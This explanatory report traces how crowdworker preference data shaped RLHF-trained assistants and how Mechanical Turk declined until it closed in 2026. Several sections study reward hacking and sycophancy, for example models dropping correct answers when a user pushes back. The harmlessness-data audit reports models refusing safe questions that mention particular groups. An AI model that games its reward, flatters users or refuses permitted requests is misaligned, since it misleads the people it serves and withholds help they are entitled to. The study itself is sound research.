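Bai and colleagues started with US workers on Mechanical Turk who held Amazon's "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them were producing roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of these workers' conversations and kept the ones who wrote varied and sophisticated messages, on the theory that good writers would also judge responses well. They didn't select anyone for the quality of those judgments.

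They also hired people through Upwork, a freelancing site. This gave them a core group of about 30, roughly half from each site. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 80% of the data, partly because they earned a fee per task and worked faster, while Upwork freelancers could earn an hourly wage. A second group from Mechanical Turk mainly did the harmlessness task and worked less regularly.

If 20 people made 80% of the first 86,000 comparisons, each made about 3,400 on average. The "human preferences" in the data are therefore largely those of a few dozen Americans. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only 63% of about 320 comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

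### From choices to scores

A reward model (Bai and colleagues call it a preference model) is a language model that reads a conversation and gives the latest reply a score, r. The difference between two scores predicts which reply a worker would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a user shares a poem and asks what the assistant thinks. Reply A praises it and scores 1.2, while reply B points out a clumsy rhyme and scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a worker prefers the praise is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 if the worker chooses the praise and −log 0.31 = 1.17 if the worker chooses the criticism. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen reply's score and lowering the other's. If workers choose praise 56 times out of 100, the difference settles at log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24.

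Next comes reward training, in which the assistant writes replies to prompts and the reward model's scores take the place of points in a game. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from the workers' conversations and 369,000 that a language model had written in the same style. The quantity to maximise was

r_total = r − λ · D

where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the assistant has moved from the model it started as, and λ sets the penalty for moving. They set λ at 0.001. Since D usually stayed below 100, the penalty was less than 0.1 points, and the researchers suspected they could have done without it.

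The score only predicts what workers would choose, and an assistant can exploit errors in that prediction. To measure this, Bai and colleagues split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained an assistant against one of the two. The scores from both reward models rose together until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other.

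The reward model could also favor polished answers that were wrong. In one test, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other answer is confident and detailed but wrong. For example, it gives the number of electors as 270, when there are 538. The reward model scored the wrong answer much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer themselves, so it may have differed from anything in the reward model's training data.

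### What workers said and what they liked

In Anthropic's collection, workers wrote the user's side of the conversation, and models wrote almost all of the replies. Upwork freelancers could edit replies, but this affected less than 10% of the last batch of data. If an assistant trained on workers' choices between replies flatters its users, it is very unlikely to have copied the flattery from replies the workers wrote. It may have learned that workers liked flattery, or it may have flattered people before this training began.

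Researchers call such flattery sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. Like the negotiators that feigned interest, an assistant trained for reward can score well by giving users a false impression.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined what the workers had liked. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted the model

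P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−Σαᵢφᵢ)

where φᵢ is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and αᵢ is the weight of that feature. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as Anthropic's largest reward model.

No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Workers also preferred truthful replies.

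The analysis treats the 15,000 comparisons as independent, although a small number of people made most of them. It also can't show why workers preferred agreement. Workers judged replies to their own questions, so a worker with a mistaken belief might have chosen the reply that repeated it simply because it looked correct. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suspect in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that having the same person ask and judge makes reward models more sycophantic, but they didn't test this.

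Sharma and colleagues ran another experiment, using 266 common misconceptions, in which the judges were not the users. Workers without internet access compared a sycophantic reply, which agreed with the misconception, with one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model for Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant, was trained partly on the 2022 choices. It also usually preferred the explained correction, but chose the sycophantic reply for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, it chose the sycophantic reply 95% of the time. However, the sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts at each.

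### How a mild taste can become a strong habit

Perfect imitation of people who praised 56% of poems would stop at 56%, but reward training can go much further. Shapira and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of one reply over another by

e^(β · Δ)

where Δ is the difference between their scores and β is 1/λ, the strength of the training. Take the gap of 0.24 from above and an assistant that starts out praising half of all poems. With β at 1 it will praise 56% of them, and with β at 10 about 92%. At Bai and colleagues' setting, β is 1,000, and the assistant would praise practically every poem. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but it pushes in the same direction.

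Training will not affect an assistant that is sure of a fact and never agrees with the user's mistake, because training can strengthen only replies the assistant sometimes gives.

Reward training will also reduce sycophancy wherever corrections score higher. To find out how often that happens, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. For each, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that were accurate, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

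Results for Anthropic's own assistant were mixed too. Sharma and colleagues found that as reward training of Claude 2 went on, its feedback on a text depended more on whether users had said they liked it, and it more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the chosen replies repeated such mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reward training began, so its earlier training must have contributed.

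Other assistants of that period behaved similarly. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and changed its answer to India.

### An audit of the harmlessness data

More than 200 models have used Anthropic's data, according to Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They read about 4,200 conversations from the harmlessness data and sorted them by the reply marked as better:

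- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused or explained what was wrong with the request.
- 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense.
- 43.7% were harmful, and counted as better only because the alternative was worse.

The auditors judged the conversations themselves, most of them only once, so the exact percentages depend on their judgement. The auditors suggest that workers preferred a failed reply to a toxic one. But workers were asked to pick the more harmful reply, so the "better" reply was the one they didn't pick, and not necessarily one they liked.

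To see what models learn from this, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models on the helpfulness data alone and on the full collection. They then tested the models on unsafe questions and on safe questions that contain alarming words or mention particular groups.

| Model | Training data | Refused unsafe questions | Refused safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
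| GPT-2 Large | Full | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 62.5% | 26.0% |

The harmlessness data made the models refuse more unsafe requests. However, the program that counted refusals looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it also counted some expressions of confusion, such as "I'm so sorry I don't understand". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on all the data and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data. All three models first imitated the better replies and then trained on the comparisons, so they could have copied this wording directly from the failed replies.

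Refusal rates also varied with the group a question mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe questions that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness data, where the user is usually trying to provoke the model, so a model can learn to refuse questions just because they contain those words. Removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such words lowered GPT-2's refusal rate on safe questions from 33.7% to 23.2%, but barely changed Pythia's.

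Bai and colleagues had already described part of the problem in 2022. Some of their early assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They explained that a flat refusal could earn a high harmlessness score, and that models learned from the data what to avoid but not how to answer a harmful request well. They planned to have workers choose the best reply instead. In a follow-up later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used human choices to train its initial assistants only for helpfulness. It used AI judgements for harmlessness.

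Many users of the data gave these limits less attention. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Bai and colleagues, and fewer than half were about safety. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often treating it as an unavoidable consequence of safety rather than a possible result of poor data.

### Where newer models learn to flatter

Companies keep the training recipes of leading commercial assistants secret, so researchers have looked for the origin of sycophancy in smaller open models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. These stages are usually pretraining on general text, imitation training on example answers, and preference training on pairs of better and worse replies. Some models also go through reward training on problems with checkable answers.

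The results depend heavily on the test. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and complained that researchers weren't asking people whether they found the replies sycophantic.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests. The first measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user argued against it. The second measured how often it agreed with the user's opinions, where 50% is neutral. The third measured habits in personal advice, such as validating the user's feelings and accepting doubtful assumptions.

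| Test | Model | Pretrained | After imitation | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
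| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the flattery in personal advice had appeared by the end of imitation training. The largest later increase, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came during its final training stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

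Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. After the model answered a factual question correctly, they challenged it with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model gave in 12% of the time after imitation training and 32% after preference training.

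Both studies found that preference training made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, but they differ on how much. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. Blank and colleagues used 1,000 questions that every model in their study could answer, so many were probably easy, and a model may take longer to give in on easy questions. Yang and colleagues' challenges progressed from simple objections to arguments with citations, which may explain why OLMo 3 gave in so often even before preference training. Both studies also found that Tülu 3 gave in slightly less often after preference training, so the effect depends on the training data.

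Blank and colleagues traced the rise in OLMo 3 to how its developers had made the pairs. In half of them, the developers labelled the reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better and the reply from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as worse, without anyone judging the replies individually. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a challenge. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time, and the rate fell to 0.6% when they swapped the labels.

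The data contained no overt examples of a model giving in to a user. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs of replies involved a user correcting a fact, and in those both replies did what the user asked. Training a model to imitate only the better replies produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. A model can therefore learn this kind of sycophancy from the difference between two sets of harmless-looking replies, without copying an example of it or learning that people like it.

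In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement about earlier stages. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and measured separately how strongly a model favoured its own answer and how far a user's claim shifted that preference. Suppose a pretrained model favours its answer by 1 unit of log-odds and the claim shifts this by 1.5, so the model changes its answer. If a later version favours its answer by 5 and the claim shifts this by 3, it keeps its answer, although the claim had twice the effect. Counting only changed answers would make the later version look less sycophantic.

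A wrong claim in the question influenced every pretrained model's answers, and it had more effect when it came from a professor than from a stranger described as usually wrong. Later training largely preserved this order. But some of the effect has little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B, even though it isn't an endorsement of B.

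When the user wrote only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, but every later version gave in more often. In Tülu 3, imitation training alone caused the model to give in more often, and preference training then reduced this tendency. When the user suggested a particular wrong answer, the later versions adopted it for 61 to 100% of the questions they had originally got right.

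These findings don't rule out human preferences as a cause of flattery in commercial assistants. Much of the preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 relied on judgements by GPT models, so it is weak evidence of how training on human judgements would have affected them. Human preferences may also have had an earlier influence. Yang and colleagues point out that many of the examples used for imitation training came from commercial models that had already gone through preference training. An open model could therefore be copying flattery that another model had learned from people's choices.

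As a first check, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly different training data activated a pattern in the models that is linked to sycophancy. A Stanford collection of human preferences scored lower than both the imitation and the preference data. But the measure may partly reflect a cheerful tone, since the highest-scoring data often contained words such as "glad" and "fun".

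## Workers using language models, and the closure of Mechanical Turk

Open models may have picked up some of their flattery from examples that commercial models wrote, but their developers knew where those examples came from. By 2023, researchers who paid Mechanical Turk workers for human writing were sometimes unknowingly getting ChatGPT's writing instead. The quality of Mechanical Turk data had already been declining for years, for reasons unrelated to language models.

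### The alarm of 2018

In the summer of 2018, researchers in several fields noticed a sudden rise in poor answers to their surveys on Mechanical Turk. Many came from the same few map coordinates. Ryan (2018), in *Data contamination on MTurk*, found repeated coordinates in a study of about 1,000 people, although its second round had excluded everyone who completed the first.

Many researchers suspected that bots were answering their studies. TurkPrime, a company that sold tools for running studies on Mechanical Turk, traced about 60 of the repeated locations to server farms, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *These Aren't the Bots You're Looking For*. People abroad can connect through an American server to get past a location filter, and this turned out to be far more common than automated answers. When TurkPrime showed people a picture of an eggplant, a little over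 half of those who had masked their location called it a "brinjal", the Indian English word.

The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research about everything* (2018) reports that almost a quarter of the people in a September 2018 study had foreign or masked internet addresses. Some Americans mask their addresses for privacy or while travelling, so masking doesn't prove fraud. But in two further surveys, covering 2,010 people, those with masked addresses failed more attention and quality checks than any other group, including people with unmasked foreign addresses.

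The share of masked and foreign IP addresses had jumped since February 2018, after researchers collected Deal or No Deal and PersonaChat. However, such addresses also appear in surveys from as early as 2015, so some of the "US workers" in those two datasets may have been outside the US.

A worker can click through a survey at random, but in a paired conversation the partner will probably notice random replies, and so will a researcher who reads the transcript. The damage to dialogue data was therefore probably smaller than the damage these studies found in surveys, though they didn't examine conversations.

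### Attention checks and rival panels

One remedy was a list of vetted workers. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* describes how CloudResearch, formerly TurkPrime, compiled one using data from thousands of academic researchers. Other researchers moved to Prolific, which recruits its own participants.

Staff at Prolific published a comparison that favoured Prolific, and CloudResearch objected that the staff had switched off many of CloudResearch's filters. For *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023), Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, who had no ties to either company, gave the same survey to about 500 people from each of several sources. On Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch and Prolific, they required participants to have a 95% approval rating and at least 100 earlier surveys.

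| | Mechanical Turk | CloudResearch list | Prolific | University students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled a colour named in the consent form | 75.8% | 95.8% | 98.6% | 92.8% |
| Gave a sensible comment or left the box blank | 82.2% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Had a location no other participant shared | 53.4% | 90.1% | 89.9% | Not counted |
| Knew which video they had watched | 52.2% | 81.8% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
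| Described their own answers as good data | 54.4% | 79.8% | 85.9% | 77.1% |
| Met the full standard for high quality | 26.4% | 62.0% | 67.9% | 52.8% |

The bottom row gives the share of Mechanical Turk workers who counted as high quality. To qualify, a worker could fail no more than one of the five attention checks, and also had to have a unique location, finish in a plausible time and rate their own answers as good. More than three-quarters of workers passed each check, so much of the low total comes from workers who shared a location or admitted that their answers were poor.

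The video question is easier to interpret. People chose among three descriptions, so a guess would be right a third of the time. If everyone who didn't remember the video guessed, the Mechanical Turk workers' score of 52.2% means that about 28% of them remembered it, compared with about 75% of people on Prolific.

The CloudResearch participants, who were also Mechanical Turk workers, did nearly as well as people on Prolific. The marketplace therefore still had plenty of careful workers in 2023, but its ordinary filters didn't pick them out. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* gives a likely reason. Academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes a study, even if their answers are bad, so careless workers can keep good approval ratings. A high-quality participant cost Douglas and colleagues $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $1.90 on Prolific.

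By 2024, the approval rating hardly distinguished one worker from another. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025) compared workers recruited without restrictions, workers with a 95% approval rating and workers with Amazon's Masters qualification. Its questionnaire about mobile phones included two simple sums and three statements with obvious answers, such as that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad.

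Nearly everyone got the sums right, but only about 40% of the first two groups also agreed that a student who failed an important exam would be upset and that a marathon runner in extreme heat would be tired. Fewer than 20% passed all five checks, compared with at least 90% of the Masters. Only the strongest possible disagreement counted as correct on the cancer question, but that doesn't explain the failures on the two easier statements.

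Removing the workers who failed checks didn't fix the data. Shimoni and Axelrod asked each question twice in different words and measured how well each person's two sets of answers matched. The average correlation was 0.11 for unrestricted workers and only 0.16 for those who passed the four easier checks, while the Masters averaged about 0.7.

These results support Anthropic's decision to recruit Masters for its helpfulness data. They are less informative about Deal or No Deal and *CaSiNo*, which required workers to have a 95% rating and thousands or hundreds of completed tasks. Shimoni and Axelrod didn't test that combination, and they note that a 95% rating alone was enough to get good data a decade earlier.

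### Forty-six summaries

A worker who hands a task to a language model can still pass an attention check. To find out how common this was, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, posted a writing task on Mechanical Turk around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release:

1. Workers earned $1 for summarising the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. The researchers had 16 abstracts and received 48 summaries from 44 workers. After removing duplicates, they had 46.
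2. They trained a small language model to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. The human examples were the original abstracts and 128 summaries from an earlier study of the same task. ChatGPT wrote another 320 summaries from the workers' instructions. On examples held back from training, the classifier was right 99% of the time.
3. They ran the classifier on the 46 new summaries. It gave 21 of them (46%) at least a 50% chance of being ChatGPT's work. With the bar raised to 98%, the number fell to 15 (33%).
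4. They compared the results with a log of each worker's keystrokes and pasting.

The range of 33 to 46% therefore comes from two settings of the classifier, and the keystroke log served only as a check. The stricter setting labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared less than a tenth of the abstract's text in one continuous stretch, it labelled 10 as model-written. This is consistent with workers pasting text from ChatGPT rather than from the abstract.

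The estimate is very uncertain because there were so few summaries. The 95% interval runs from 20 to 45% for the lower figure and from 31 to 61% for the higher one. These intervals account for chance in who took the task but not for the classifier's mistakes. The classifier was right on all five typed summaries, which is reassuring, but a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of typed summaries would get all five right one time in twenty. Its high score on held-back examples is better evidence, although the human summaries in that test came from an earlier group of workers.

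Press reports of the marketplace's closure presented the result differently. TechRadar wrote that 46% of "surveyed workers" had relied on AI, and The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) applied "up to 46%" to the platform's workers in general. The study wasn't a survey, and the 46% is the higher of two estimates based on a single task, which the researchers chose partly because it was tedious for people and easy for a language model.

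### Asking workers to write for themselves

In a follow-up with larger samples, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the same task to 168 Prolific participants on 3 July 2023. The classifier marked a third of the summaries as model-written, and the share was about 35% under two methods that adjust for its errors or uncertainty. Many Prolific participants also used language models, though they may have paid more attention than workers on Mechanical Turk.

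Three weeks later, the researchers tried to prevent this with another 720 people. Some got an indirect request to summarise the abstract "in your own words", and others got a direct request not to use a language model. The researchers also showed some people the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy it, and disabled copying and pasting for others. The table gives the estimated share of summaries that a model wrote.

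| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with an obstacle cut the share by almost half. Each group had only about 80 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The precautions had drawbacks. People who got the direct request and seemed to have written their own summaries included about 6 percentage points fewer of the abstract's key terms. Disabling pasting also removes one of the best clues that someone has used a model. Asking people afterwards is unreliable. Of the 31 participants who had finished impossibly fast or pasted in leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted using it.

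Veselovsky and colleagues expected their figures to become outdated quickly. Models were already learning to read images, which weakened one of the two obstacles, and browser tools could call a model without the worker copying any text.

Both studies used summaries, so their percentages don't carry over directly to conversations. Self-dialogues, in which one worker writes both sides, seem the most exposed because a worker can request the whole conversation in one prompt. Using a model in a live chat takes more effort because the worker has to consult it at every turn. But workers in Fainberg and colleagues' paired chats averaged 37 seconds per reply, enough time to copy a message into ChatGPT and paste back the answer.

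### Copying a copy

If some "human" transcripts come from a language model, researchers can no longer tell what a newly trained model inherited from people. Suppose people use a tactic in a share h of conversations, a language model uses it in a share m, and workers used the model to write a share s of the transcripts. The tactic will then appear in the collection at a rate of

(1 − s)h + sm

Suppose people feign interest in 10% of negotiations and a language model does so in 2%. If the model wrote a third of the transcripts in a collection, the rate in the collection is 7.3%, and a new model that imitates the collection perfectly will show the same rate. If reward training then raises the new model's rate to 10%, researchers will conclude that the reward made it more manipulative than people, when it has only reached the human rate. If the language model instead feigned interest more often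 than people do, the collection would overstate the human rate.

The mixture of human and ChatGPT text also makes it harder to tell whether a model's habits come from imitation or from reward training. ChatGPT was trained with rewards based on human preferences. When a worker pastes in one of its flattering replies, the flattery enters the transcripts and looks like something a person chose to write. A model trained only to imitate those transcripts can then pick up a habit that began with reward training, even though its own developers used none.

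Workers' use of language models can also make the data more uniform. The Prolific summaries that the classifier attributed to a model scored 45.6% on a measure of how similar texts are to one another, compared with 27.1% for the rest. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that such data may lose less common human behaviours, which are needed both for research and for training models. Manipulative tactics are often among these behaviours. In PersuasionForGood, workers appealed to guilt in about 1% of their messages, so even a modest shift towards a model's standard phrasing could remove most of the examples.

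The main collections of workers' dialogues avoided this problem because researchers gathered them before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Later tests that used workers as conversation partners are more likely to be affected. For example, Liao and colleagues reported in 2024 how well their negotiating model did against Mechanical Turk workers. If some of those workers used a chatbot, the score partly measures how well the model bargains with another language model.

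### The closure

Amazon tried to give Mechanical Turk a new role in 2018 by offering the workers as annotators for SageMaker, its machine-learning service. In early July 2026, Amazon announced that the marketplace would take no new customers from 30 July, and said in a banner that the change wouldn't affect existing users. Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support*, predicted that the marketplace would soon shut down completely.

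News of the full closure came on 25 August 2026. Kauffman writes that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the notice on the site, and that most of the workers she encountered heard about it from one another. A bulk email followed two days later. Mechanical Turk shut on 30 September.

The only reason Amazon gave was that it regularly evaluates its services and had decided to close this one "following an assessment". Workers describe a longer decline. Krista Pawloski began on the site in 2008 and later became an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, published by In These Times, she writes that Amazon had been "quietly divesting for years" while competitors took over the work. She told CNBC that some people were still working on the site almost full time. Kauffman, also an organiser, accuses technology companies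 of building businesses on badly paid workers and walking away when the arrangement stops suiting them.

The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) argues that workers' use of language models had made the platform less valuable as a source of human data. That may have contributed to Amazon's decision to close it, but Amazon hasn't said so, and the loss of customers to competitors would be enough to explain the closure.

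According to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to judge finished work and pay bonuses, and workers had until 30 November to check their payment settings. Transaction records remain available until 28 January 2027.

Researchers can still study the old transcripts, but they can't repeat the experiments on the same marketplace. For instance, they can't rerun PersuasionForGood there with its page of persuasion tips removed to learn which tactics the workers would have thought of themselves. They could try it on Prolific, but any difference in the results might come from the new participants, or from chatbots they consult, rather than from removing the tips.

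### Vendors, panels and model-written conversations

Much of the paid work has moved to companies that select their workers more carefully. The Decoder names Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply AI laboratories with vetted experts for difficult judgements. Pawloski lists Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific as competitors that gained from Mechanical Turk's decline. Experts may write better answers than people earning a few cents a task, but they are a different group writing under different instructions, and outsiders usually can't check what those instructions encourage.

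Academic researchers can use Prolific, as Chawla and colleagues did after getting poor work from Mechanical Turk. Prolific's workers read the questions, but the 2023 results show that researchers who want human writing need stronger safeguards than an attention check.

Researchers can also have a model write the conversations and report that they did, so that no one mistakes the model's habits for people's. Jin and colleagues did this with GPT-4, and Ma and colleagues did it with GPT-5.5 for part of their training data.

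The Prolific summaries roughly illustrate the trade-off between quality and variety. Those that the classifier attributed to a model kept 40.1% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31.2% for the others, but were much more alike. Including more of the key facts usually improves a summary, but being more complete doesn't necessarily improve a conversation, since hesitation and misunderstanding are part of how people talk.

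Workers and models can be compared more closely on games that both have played. In Deal or No Deal, pairs of workers failed to reach a deal in about 20% of negotiations. The language models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested failed in about 0.2% when playing each other, and Liao and colleagues' copies of GPT-3.5 failed in more than 90%. The models, prompts and exact set-ups differed, so these figures don't show how models bargain in general, but the training data for a negotiation model could depend heavily on which model researchers pick to write it.

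When one model writes both sides of a conversation, as GPT-4 did for Jin and colleagues, neither speaker can really deceive the other, just as in a self-dialogue. Model-written conversations also lack some of the evidence that workers provided. When a PersuasionForGood worker promised to donate, the researchers recorded how much that person then gave. A character in a GPT-4 story can make the same promise, but there is no actual donation to record.
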